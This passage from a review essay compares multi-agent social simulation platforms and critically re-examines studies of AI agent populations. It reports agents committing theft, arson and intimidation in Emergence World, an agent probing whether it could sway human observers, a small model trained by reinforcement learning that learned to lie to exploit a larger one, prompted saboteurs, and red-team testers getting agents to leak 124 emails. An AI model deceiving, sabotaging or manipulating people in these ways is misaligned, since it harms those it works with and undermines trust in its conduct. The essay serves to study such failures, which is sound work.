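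The table compares Concordia with the version of AgentSociety that Piao and colleagues tested and the agents that Ahn and colleagues ran in Minecraft.

| | Concordia | AgentSociety | Project Sid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides outcomes | A game master, usually with a language model | Code for the city and economy; a model for simple acts such as sleeping | Minecraft's rules; a model for drafting laws |
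| What is grounded | Whatever the researcher tracks in code | Position, travel, money, wages and taxes | Position, belongings, crafting and tax deposits |
| Population | Small casts, such as six traders | Hundreds to 1,000 in experiments; 10,000 in speed tests | Mostly 25 to 50; 500 in the largest run analysed |
| Length of run | As many scenes or turns as the researcher sets | From two simulated days to 120 economic steps | 20 minutes to about four hours of real time |
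| Memory | A searchable store of sentences, plus components | Fixed profile, changing status, linked streams of events and reactions | Working, short-term and long-term memory |
| Built-in motives | None, unless the researcher adds them | Ranked needs and six emotions | No innate drives; goals and traits come from prompts |
| Models | Any; Gemma 2 in the 2024 contest | A choice of several; DeepSeek-V3 in speed tests | Mainly GPT-4o |
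| Logging | History of events; saved state after each turn | Database of states, thoughts, messages and survey answers | Actions, goals, chats and belongings |

All the models in the table are now old, so the numbers are a poor guide to how current agents would behave. The strengths and weaknesses of the three designs depend less on which model is used.

### A bread shortage on each platform

If a researcher created a food shortage on each platform and a few agents ended up with most of the bread, something other than collective failure could explain the result, and that explanation could differ between platforms.

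In Concordia, the game master may have written the hoard into the story, perhaps by giving one villager a secret cellar. Counting the loaves in code would prevent that.

In AgentSociety, code tracks money and purchases, but the scaffold follows Maslow in ranking hunger above friendship. Agents would probably buy bread for themselves before helping their neighbours. The log would look like a collapse of solidarity, even though the ranking had determined this behaviour before the run began. A researcher could test whether the needs module caused the hoarding by reversing the ranking or removing the module and checking whether it stops.

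In Minecraft, an agent that bakes loaf after loaf may be stuck in a loop, much as others fixated on oak logs. Its neighbours may have no bread because they can't find the wheat field. The researcher could put the baker alone in a world with the same supplies. If it still bakes 60 loaves, it probably isn't hoarding to keep bread from others.

The platforms also differ in the failures they could reveal. Concordia is best for studying harm that depends on an agent inventing something, such as forged ration coupons, but a cast of six is too small to show a rumour overwhelming a city. AgentSociety can show that, as well as traffic jams and moderation rules that fail at scale. Project Sid is good for studying broken promises with material consequences, because the game records who handed over what. It is much worse for studying how agents fail to build things together, since its agents couldn't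 see the world and had poor spatial skills.

Ahn and colleagues say that their agents lack robust innate drives, including the drive to survive. If the agents stayed peaceful through a famine, the lack of a survival drive might explain it, so the result would be weak evidence that AI agents share well.

Running without turns also means that delays can be mistaken for choices. Project Sid's tax window lasted only 20 seconds, so an agent that was too far away or waiting for a reply from its model could have looked like a tax evader. In its runs with over 1,000 agents, the overloaded game server made some agents stop responding at times, which could be mistaken for apathy. In AgentSociety's speed tests with 10,000 agents, the average model call took from 3.5 to 52.5 seconds, depending on how the software grouped the agents. If some agents get slower replies than others, server load may help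 determine who hears a rumour first. Researchers can detect these effects by logging when each reply arrives and checking whether the slow agents are also the ones that appear selfish or uncooperative.

### Does the environment matter as much as the agents?

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that such details can dominate a result. They split each step of a simulation into five parts:

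1. A visibility rule determines what each agent sees.
2. A scheduler picks which agents act.
3. Each chosen agent's model produces an action.
4. The software updates the agents' memories and beliefs.
5. The environment and the network of relationships change.

The model chooses the action only in the third part. Whoever builds the sandbox largely decides the other four, as well as the starting state, including who knows whom and what each agent already believes. Li and Tao recommend publishing all these choices, changing them one at a time, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

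Their paper is a position paper without experiments, but the platforms provide some evidence for its position. In AgentSociety, changing the moderation rule changed how far inflammatory messages spread. In Project Sid, freezing the law stopped the influencers from affecting payments. But removing parts of the agents' scaffold also changed the outcome of the tax experiment. These results show that both the environment and the agents matter, but not which matters more.

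An experiment could compare the effects of the schedule and the model by varying both. Suppose agents hoard in 20% of runs when they take turns and 60% when they all act at once. With a different model, the figures are 25% and 65%. Changing the schedule then raises hoarding by 40 percentage points, while changing the model raises it by only five, so it would be misleading to blame the hoarding mainly on a greedy model. With other models or a more extreme prompt, the model might matter more than the schedule, so there is probably no general answer.

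Li and Tao also distinguish between information that exists and information that agents are aware of. The hurricane experiment sent agents weather updates, whereas real warnings reach some people late and others not at all. Writing "there is a food shortage" into every prompt similarly skips the stage when only a few agents know, which may be when a rumour causes a panic.

One objection to coding more of the environment is that agents then only narrate a result that the rules already fixed. Li and Tao accept this danger, but reply that removing explicit rules only moves the assumptions into prompts and scheduling, where they are harder to inspect. This is a good reply, because when someone in Concordia threatens to burn down a stall, nobody can read in the code the assumptions behind its game master's rulings. The objection still matters for safety tests. If the code allows agents to steal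 bread but not to poison it, the test can't show whether they would poison it.

### Worlds that change their own rules

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue, more radically, that predefined tasks and narrow measures can't capture how societies change. They say agents should be able to reshape their environment and be reshaped by it, and researchers should welcome unpredictable results. They also point out that simulations rarely include the breakdown of institutions or the formation of coalitions, and those that do usually restrict them to a small set of rules.

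Project Sid's constitution is a modest step in this direction, since agents changed a rule and then lived under it. But the researchers set the timetable, and the agents had only ten minutes under the new rule. They couldn't abolish elections or found a rival village with its own chest. A 20-minute run is also too short to show a tax system becoming corrupt if that takes months.

Chen and colleagues offer no experiment showing that open-ended worlds reveal failures that fixed ones miss, although they probably would. Open-ended worlds are also harder to compare. If one village has abolished taxes by the second hour and another has invented fines, a difference in theft between them could have many causes. Ahn and colleagues say that their agents can't show how democracy or money would first arise, because the models learned about both from human writing. This limit may apply to any sandbox.

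A researcher can have some of both by letting a world develop freely, saving it when something worrying begins, and starting many copies from that point. The researcher keeps the suspected cause, such as a new law or an aggressive merchant, in half the copies and removes it from the other half. Because the copies share the same history, a consistent difference between the two halves is good evidence that the suspected cause matters in that world. Concordia's saved turns make this easy. In a world without turns, the researcher would also have to save messages on their way to agents and replies the model hadn't finished.

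## What did the Emergence World experiment find?

Emergence World is a simulated town in which ten agents lived for 15 days under laws they could rewrite, far longer than the ten minutes Project Sid's agents had under their amended tax. Emergence AI, the New York company that built the platform, compared five copies of the town in its May 2026 announcement, *Emergence World*. Four copies ran on one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth mixed all four models.

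The announcement's most important claim for safety research is that Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves turned to intimidation and theft when they lived alongside other models in the mixed town. The company calls this "normative drift". If the claim is right, this is a population effect that solo tests would miss. However, the evidence consists of three violations by one agent.

### A town where agents can starve

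The town has over 40 places, including a library, a police station and a Town Hall. Its weather follows New York's, and agents can read real news and search the internet. They act only through more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. For example, agents have to go to the Town Hall to vote. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships.

The same ten characters live in every copy. Flora, the resource strategist, tries to control how money flows. Mira, the behaviour analyst, runs social experiments on its neighbours. Kade, the risk researcher, is supposed to take gambles that others avoid.

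Every agent has an energy level that falls constantly, and the agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Agents start with three credits and earn more by pitching their achievements to the others, who vote on who gets a grant. An agent therefore needs its neighbours' approval to survive for long.

Agents can also vote to kill each other. Like any other law, this requires support from 70% of the agents. When ten are alive, that means the proposer and six others.

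The scaffold forbids violence, theft and arson but gives every agent a tool for each. The theft tool, for example, takes all of a victim's credits, up to ten, and carries a warning that stealing is a crime. The designers included these tools to see whether agents would use them.

### How the five towns ended

The table shows one run of each town. The survival and crime figures come from the announcement. The voting figures come from *Five Worlds, Five Fates* (Tyl, 2026), which collected them from the company's charts.

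| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes cast | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 332 | 98% |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 161 | 73% |
| Grok | 0, after about four days | 183 | 10 | 35 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 2 | 0 | none cast |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 178 | 63% |

The Grok town's agents burned down the police station and then all died. No punch or fire killed any of them directly, because agents could die only by running out of energy or losing a vote. Theft could have contributed to the deaths, since a robbed agent may be unable to pay for its next recharge.

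The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules, but they didn't do what they needed to survive. This may be incompetence, but it could also be a collective failure, because credits depend on other agents' votes. Testing one GPT-5-mini agent alone could help distinguish these explanations only if the researchers gave it another source of credits, since it would have nobody to vote for its pitches.

Emergence AI describes the Claude town's 98% share of yes votes as a "rubber-stamp dynamic", even though the prompt had told agents not to vote for everything. The voting rule may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted yes, and the Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. Voting usually stopped before everyone had voted, and an agent with doubts could choose not to vote. Still, if a quarter of the agents had regularly objected, more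 than 2% of the votes would probably have been against.

An audit of the logs confirmed more lies in the town with no crimes than in any other town. Most came from agents that begged for credits while they still had some.

In the most widely retold episode, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Tyl places the story in the Gemini town, after Mira and Flora had become a couple and set fire to the town hall. But the removal can't have happened in the Gemini run in the table, because all ten agents survived that run and no town ever added a new agent. It must have happened in the mixed town or in another run.

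Emergence AI also reports that Mira tested whether its billboard posts could influence the humans watching. Mira's role description included instructions to run social experiments and influence behaviour, which makes the test less surprising, although Emergence AI presents it as behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed.

### 352 crimes or 237?

The researchers later broke down the mixed town's violations by agent. Their figures add up to 237, compared with 352 in the announcement and the press.

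| Agent | Role | Model | Violence | Thefts | Arsons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
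| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two totals may differ because they count different things. The GitHub page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* lists intimidation among the crimes that its public-order indicator covers, while the later breakdown is supposed to include only successful punches, thefts and arsons. If so, the 115 violations missing from the breakdown would be threats.

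But Kade's row doesn't fit, because the researchers describe its three violations as one threat and two thefts. The breakdown therefore includes at least one act of intimidation. The arson figures don't match either. In describing Flora's campaign, the researchers attribute 56 arsons to it, twice the 28 in their table. Adding the other 28 would still leave the total 87 short of 352.

The gap most likely comes from a change in counting rules, but the published descriptions don't show which change. The announcement and the later analysis probably describe the same run, because the announcement shows crime in the mixed town climbing steeply until 8 April, and a separate automated count in the later analysis also jumps on that day. Recounting the successful calls to each tool in the raw log would settle the cause of the gap.

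Two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations (91%). Both ran on Gemini, but so did Anchor, which committed only three even though its role description recommended "physical confrontations". The researchers argue that violation rates depend on the model, not the role, but the difference between Flora and Anchor suggests that the role, or what happened to each agent during the run, also matters a lot.

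### Did the Claude agents drift?

Emergence AI writes that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The two Claude-based agents, Kade and Lovely, took 8,168 actions in total, and Kade committed all three of their violations. Lovely took about half of the actions without committing a violation, and spent some of its time building a brick monument to agents that had died.

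Could chance explain why Claude agents had three violations in the mixed town and none in their own? Suppose Claude agents have the same small probability of a violation at every action in either town. Given that three violations happened, the probability that all of them fall in the mixed town is:

P = (M / (M + N))³

Here M is the number of actions by Claude agents in the mixed town and N is the number in the Claude town. The published count for the Claude town covers only Kade, an agent that took 1,826 actions. If the other nine agents were about as active, N is roughly 18,000 and P is about 3%, which would be moderate evidence against chance.

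Comparing Kade only with itself holds both the role and the model constant. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town, so P rises to 33%, and chance becomes a reasonable explanation.

Both calculations also assume that the three violations were independent, but they were really one episode. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The probability that a single episode would fall in the mixed town is about 31% using all the Claude agents and 69% using Kade alone, so the counts can't establish drift.

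The log contains better evidence that the other agents mattered. Nobody in the Claude town burned anything, so agents there had no arson to retaliate for. Kade's threat included the words "You burned my home twice", so Flora's behaviour very probably caused Kade's.

The company defines drift as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers, and Kade's thefts still don't fit that definition. Kade didn't set fires as Flora did, didn't steal from anyone who had left it alone, and committed no further violations in the remaining days. An agent that had absorbed the local norms would probably have spread its crimes more widely. Putting a scripted arsonist in a town of otherwise peaceful Claude agents could help distinguish provocation from drift. If Kade still robbed the arsonist, provocation alone would be enough to explain the thefts.

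Deepak Akkil, the company researcher who built the simulated towns, gives a more specific theory in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). He says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. The Grok town offers some support, since on its first day Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor immediately punched back. Kade's case fits less well, because Flora's arson campaign had begun by day 4 and Kade waited until day 10.

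Prasenjit Dey, who heads the company's Indian operation, told the magazine that mixed populations will be common because businesses will use agents from several suppliers. That is a good reason to test for drift, though this experiment provides little evidence of it.

### Why were the Grok agents calmer in the mixed town?

The largest change, however, was a drop in violations by Grok agents, from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, where three Grok agents committed ten violations in 2,277 actions. The researchers attribute this to more peaceful neighbours encouraging restraint.

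The mixed town lasted longer than the Grok town, but a rough calculation suggests that this can explain only a small part of the fall in the Grok agents' crime rate. If Grok agents commit most of their crimes early on, extra days of peaceful activity would dilute the rate. In the Grok town, 183 crimes at a rate of 4.6% imply about 4,000 actions in four days, or 400 per agent. At that pace, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have taken about 1,200 actions in their first four days. Even if all ten of their violations had happened in those days, their rate would have been only 0.8%, less than a fifth of the rate in the Grok town.

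The mix of roles is harder to rule out. Grok ran all ten characters in its own town but only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the mixed one. Anchor and Flora, who were both involved in the Grok town's first fights, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. A fair comparison would use the same three characters in both towns. Roles probably don't account for everything, though, because Kade also had a high violation rate, 3.6%, when it ran on Grok.

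Another possibility is that Grok agents mainly provoke each other. When Blackbox punched another Grok agent, that agent punched back and the fight grew. A neighbour that walked away would end the fight without making Blackbox any more restrained. This would still be a population effect, but it would occur because fights need two willing participants, and the town's peaceful norms might play no part.

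The researchers' explanation is inconsistent. They credit a "low-violation majority" with calming the Grok agents, but praise the Claude pair for staying productive among a "high-violation majority", even though both groups lived in the same town. If peaceful neighbours explain every fall in crime and violent neighbours explain every rise, the theory fits almost any result. To test it, the researchers would have to say in advance which neighbours will influence which agents.

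The mixed town's crime count also levelled off after 8 April, but Emergence AI says this happened when seven agents died, so it may not mean that the population learned to control itself. Three agents have fewer chances to fight than ten, and if Flora or Mira was among the dead, that agent's death would have removed most of the crime.

### One run, cheaper models and live news

The company ran each town several times and says the broad outcomes were consistent, though the numbers varied. It published detailed figures for only one representative run of each town. The reported consistency is some evidence that Grok towns generally collapse and Claude towns don't. It is much weaker evidence about drift, because the published results don't show whether Kade retaliated in the other mixed runs. The Claude figure is also so small that one more theft would raise it by a third.

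The researchers chose cheaper versions of several models because 15 days of continuous activity is expensive. The Grok version also answered without the extended reasoning that other versions do first. The comparison therefore doesn't rank the companies' best models, and the differences between the towns may partly reflect how capable each model was.

All five towns received the same live news and weather at the same time, so these feeds can't easily explain why one town collapsed and another thrived. But repeating the experiment under the same conditions would require replaying the recorded feeds. Agents could also search the internet, and Emergence AI reports that some discovered other "worlds" and tried to interact with them. If any succeeded, the towns weren't fully separate.

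The prompt encouraged some of the crime. Agents had to maintain a need called influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating, along with hugging and kissing, as ways to do so, though it also described physical violence as criminal. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Because all five towns used the same wording, it can't by itself explain why Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and Claude agents none, but it may well explain why the Gemini agents chose those crimes.

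The prompts differed in one line, which named the model powering each agent. A Grok agent may have known of Grok's reputation for having few guardrails and acted accordingly. The company could test this by removing the line or naming a different model.

### What the company and its critics say

The announcement presents its findings as examples of what the platform can measure, not as causal claims about the models. This disclaimer is sensible, but it is in tension with the announcement's statement that safety is "an ecosystem property", which is a causal claim about populations.

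In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers say the agents were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation doesn't fit the Grok agents, who were punching, threatening and stealing from each other within the first 90 minutes, according to the Grok log.

Much of the press coverage repeated the drift claim without its numbers. Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, correctly reported that Claude agents contributed to the mixed town's crime but didn't mention that they committed only three of the hundreds of violations. Some coverage also got the voting figures wrong. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, said that all 332 votes in the Claude town were in favour. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put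 AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* reported that 98% of proposals passed, when 98% was the share of votes in favour.

The OECD's public database of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on the experiment, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026). According to its AI-generated summary, both Claude and Gemini "maintained order", but the Gemini town had more recorded crimes than the other four combined.

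Some commentators were more sceptical. Tyl, a developer who had built a simulated Czech town, warned that the tools, economy and rules largely determine what happens, but still valued the comparison because all five towns had the same ones. Gizmodo pointed out that the announcement didn't define a crime, and that the company sells the "formally verified safety architectures" it recommends as the remedy. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent recount of the logs, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

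Emergence AI has announced a second season on GitHub with stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. Replacing every model at once would show whether the new ones behave better, but it wouldn't explain what happened in the first season. To investigate that, the company could rerun the original mixed town with Claude playing Flora and Gemini playing Kade. The model would be the likelier cause of the arson if Gemini still burned buildings as Kade, and the role would be likelier if Claude burned them as Flora.

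## How are scarcity, defectors and saboteurs introduced?

Hunger, theft and arson built up together in Emergence World's mixed town, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. Researchers can reduce this problem by seeding a population, or deliberately adding a condition or an agent to it, such as a food shortage or a trader that cheats. They can then compare the outcome with runs that lack the addition.

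### A lake shared by five agents

GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), simulates people who share a natural resource. In its fishing version, five agents use a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The software carries out all the catches at once and tells everyone who took what, and then the agents talk. The remaining fish double by the end of the month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

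The most that the group can catch in a month without shrinking the stock is:

f(t) = max{ x : g × (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

Here h(t) is the stock in month t, x is the total catch and g is the growth factor, 2. With 100 tons in the lake, 2 × (100 − x) has to be at least 100, so the group can take up to 50 tons, or 10 tons each.

Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 30. That leaves 30 of the lake's 100 tons, which double to 60. If everyone does the same in the second month, they try to take 70 tons, and the fish are gone. The group could still have saved the lake after the first month. Catching 6 tons each would have kept the stock at 60, and catching 2 tons each would have brought it back to 100.

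Most models in 2024 couldn't keep the shared resource from collapsing for 12 months. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five each with the lake, a pasture and a polluted river, which are mathematically equivalent settings. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs and Claude 3 Opus in 46.7%, while eight of the 13 models in the main results never succeeded. These models are now outdated, and some of the collapses may not have been collective failures. Even when models chose a catch alone, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time.

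Piatti and colleagues tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a greedy member by letting four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months, then adding a fifth. They prompted the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, and it knew nothing of the group's history. Survival fell from eight runs in 15 (53.3%) to five (33.3%), which could easily be chance. But the average agent's total catch also fell, from 66.0 to 34.8 units, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 on a scale where 100 means that every agent caught the same amount. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in month four, then cut back after the others talked to it.

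Greed may not have caused all of this damage. The comparison runs had five agents from the start, while the newcomer missed three months of harvests and all earlier discussions. Even a considerate newcomer would probably have ended up with less than the others, and might have taken too much at first because it didn't know the local limit. Adding a fifth agent in month four with ordinary instructions would show how much of the damage came from greed.

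### When there isn't enough for everyone

GovSim's lake can support five moderate fishers indefinitely, so the simulation tests restraint more than how agents respond to hunger. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), each agent also needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that catches less has to use its savings, and it leaves the game permanently when those run out.

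Rehm's agents can also write laws as short computer programs. The software tries each law on a copy of the world and shows the voters the results. If a majority approves, the software enforces the law in every later round. A law can limit catches, fine members, share out a common treasury or exile someone.

Shrinking the lake creates scarcity. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

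| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch | Food needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is modest. The improvement was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Laws made almost no difference when food was short.

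The smallest lake can feed exactly four agents, so exiling one early would save the rest. Agents often proposed this. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of all proposals across the three lakes, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. To test whether the agents were too kind to exile anyone, Rehm took one exile law from a log and put versions of it to the vote in the same fixed situations. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the exile would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed nobody leaving. The agents' reluctance therefore depended heavily on how the software presented the choice.

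Rehm also tried giving the group a treasury of 100 units, which raised success in the smallest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. With the lake at its final capacity, five agents are seven units short per round, or 84 units over 12 rounds, so the treasury could have covered the whole shortage if the agents had kept the fish stock healthy and passed a law to share the money. Most groups still failed. Letting the models reason at length before deciding also raised success to 27.5%, but every successful group removed members. Rehm's measure can count a group as successful even if it exiles members, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether groups stayed together.

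### Paying to think

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put agents under pressure by making them pay for thinking. Each agent has a store of energy and loses some whenever it generates text, including its reasoning:

energy cost = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size)

A 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units of energy per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and those who answer the same question correctly split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops acting until another agent donates some to it.

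Five agents running on small open models took part in this economy for 30 rounds, with five runs per condition. When prompted to maximise their own energy, none of them donated. In every run, the three agents on the smallest models survived and the two on larger models ran out of energy. When prompted to maximise the group's total energy, the small agents kept reviving the large ones. One small agent used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. No agent in the cooperative runs gained as much energy as it used, so donating to the least efficient members may have harmed the group.

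Hansen and colleagues then tried to create scarcity by cutting the number of jobs per round from 12 to six. All three small agents still survived every competitive run, and two became more efficient in the cooperative runs. One likely reason is that each agent can attempt only one job per round, so six jobs were still enough for five agents.

Changing the energy deducted per token had a much clearer effect. When the researchers removed model size from the formula, each token used half as much energy for the smallest models and a third as much for a 9-billion-parameter one. No agent then ran out of energy, and none donated, even when the goal was cooperative. Researchers should check that some agents actually run short before attributing behavior to scarcity.

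### Scripted cheats

A researcher can also leave the resources unchanged and plant an agent that behaves badly. The agent's behaviour may come from a fixed script, a prompt, training, or a human tester's directions, and this choice determines what the experiment can show.

A scripted agent does the same thing whatever the others say to it. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, planted scripted cheats in a market of 18 traders running on DeepSeek-V3. Each trader can produce one of three goods. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. A trader that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods gains 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points. A trader that receives an offer can also cheat by taking the goods and handing over nothing.

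Ng and Shen added scripted traders that cheated every time: four in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151, when they made up 16 of the 34 traders. When honest traders could protect themselves only by talking to each other, their average score fell from 318 points in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50. Ng and Shen also tried seven sets of formal rules. Mediation worked best. Under this rule, a neutral program completes the trade if both sides agree to use it, so neither can cheat. With mediation, the average score rose from 359 to 407.

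The number of cheats grew as the run went on, so the rise may have come from the honest traders getting better at trading, and it doesn't show that mediation made the cheats harmless. A run with mediation and no cheats would distinguish between these explanations.

The total scores can also mislead because they include the first 50 rounds, before any cheat had arrived. A rule that let traders pay to punish each other finished last, with 685 points against 1,209 for conversation alone, a shortfall of 43%. But traders under that rule were already 41% behind after the first 50 rounds, with 189 points against 318. Each set of rules also had only one run.

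*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used planted agents with fixed behaviour to test whether gossip can protect a group. In its donation game, an agent can give up some of its own payoff to give a partner a larger benefit. The two never meet again, so the partner can't return the favour. Without gossip, agents on six of the eight models never gave. When recipients could tell everyone how donors had behaved, agents gave between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

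Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of cooperation can be stable if γ ≥ c/b, where c is what the giver gives up, b is what the recipient gains, and γ is how much an agent values the next round compared with the present one. If the giver gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3, for example, agents have to value the next round at least a third as much as this one. A greedy agent then loses more in future gifts than it saves by not giving.

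The researchers planted one agent that never gave or gossiped, and the others gave it less and less as its reputation spread. They then planted two colluders that never gave, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the eight models, ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, but they may have earned much less than they would have without the colluders.

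Scripted agents are good for comparing rules or models, because every group faces the same behaviour. They are less useful for estimating what a capable attacker could do, since they never change their approach when it fails.

### Prompted saboteurs

A prompted saboteur is a language-model agent whose instructions tell it to cause harm. Project Sid's influencers were also prompted agents, with a political goal. In the second part of their experiment, Ng and Shen replaced the scripted cheats with prompted saboteurs. They wrote six versions of the instructions and tested them all in the market with mediation to find the most damaging one.

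The first version of the saboteurs backfired, and honest traders scored 14% more than they had against the scripted cheats, apparently because the saboteurs gave them more opportunities to trade. The sixth version cut honest traders' score by about 13% by spreading distrust between them and wasting their time with bad offers.

Each version was run only once, so luck could explain the 13% loss as well as the 14% gain. A real effect is more plausible given that honest traders completed 1,367 trades with each other in rounds 51 to 100, compared with 1,912 when they faced scripted cheats. Ng and Shen conclude that saboteurs can damage the market but not destroy it. That is true of the six prompts they tried, but other prompts might do more harm.

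An experiment like this measures how well a group resists sabotage. It doesn't test whether agents would sabotage each other unprompted, because the researchers supplied the motive.

A researcher can make sabotage possible without asking for it. Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Across all the runs, this happened only four times, always by the same agent and always when its goal was to maximise its own energy. This is only slightly reassuring, since ruining a job earned the saboteur nothing and the prompt didn't ask agents to finish ahead of their rivals. A better test would make sabotage profitable.

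### Agents trained into greed

Training changes the model itself, so it can make an agent greedy without instructions. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) produced greedy agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that scored well.

In Trust-and-Split, one of the three two-player games, the players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each demands some of the coins. If they always give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand, that player earns 100 points and the other earns none, so each averages 50 points per round over many rounds. If both always demand everything, they split the coins equally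 and earn 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5.

Models that learned only from their own scores ended up demanding everything. Models from several families drifted towards greed in the same way, in all three games. The researchers also trained cooperative agents by rewarding them for the two players' combined score. When these agents played greedy ones, the greedy agents averaged 50.6 points and the cooperative agents 17.5.

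They then trained a small model against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, sometimes by falsely claiming that its losing hand was the winning one. GPT-OSS-120B was running with low reasoning effort, which may have made it easier to fool.

The small model lied without being told to, which is much better evidence than a prompted saboteur that deception can arise by itself. But the researchers chose a game that rewards greed, and a two-player game can't show how a larger group would respond to one greedy member.

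Piche and colleagues also tried a training method called Advantage Alignment, which encourages an agent to help its partner after the agent's own results have been good and to work against the partner after they have been bad. Agents trained this way lost only narrowly to greedy agents, by 26.2 points to 30.0. But two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

### Human testers

Human testers can change tactics when an attack fails and try attacks that nobody planned. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and they talked to people and each other on two Discord servers.

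The researchers report 11 case studies of failures, along with some attacks that didn't work. In one case, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another, a tester asked two agents to keep responding to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which isn't much text for that length of time. Neither agent had instructions about when to stop.

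A false alarm prompted this test. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, apparently endlessly, and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. Anyone who looked only at the agents' messages would have mistaken human interference for a population effect.

This method is good at finding weaknesses that nobody had thought to look for, and one clear example proves that a weakness exists. But the cases can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, and Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to do so. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and many of the cases involve one agent and one person, so the cases are better evidence of how single agents handle strangers than of collective failure.

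### Planting a cooperative agent

Researchers can use the same methods to spread good behaviour. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, the members of two five-agent teams voted on whether to cooperate with the other team or betray it. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on a larger model's arguments for cooperation and placed it in a team with four unmodified copies.

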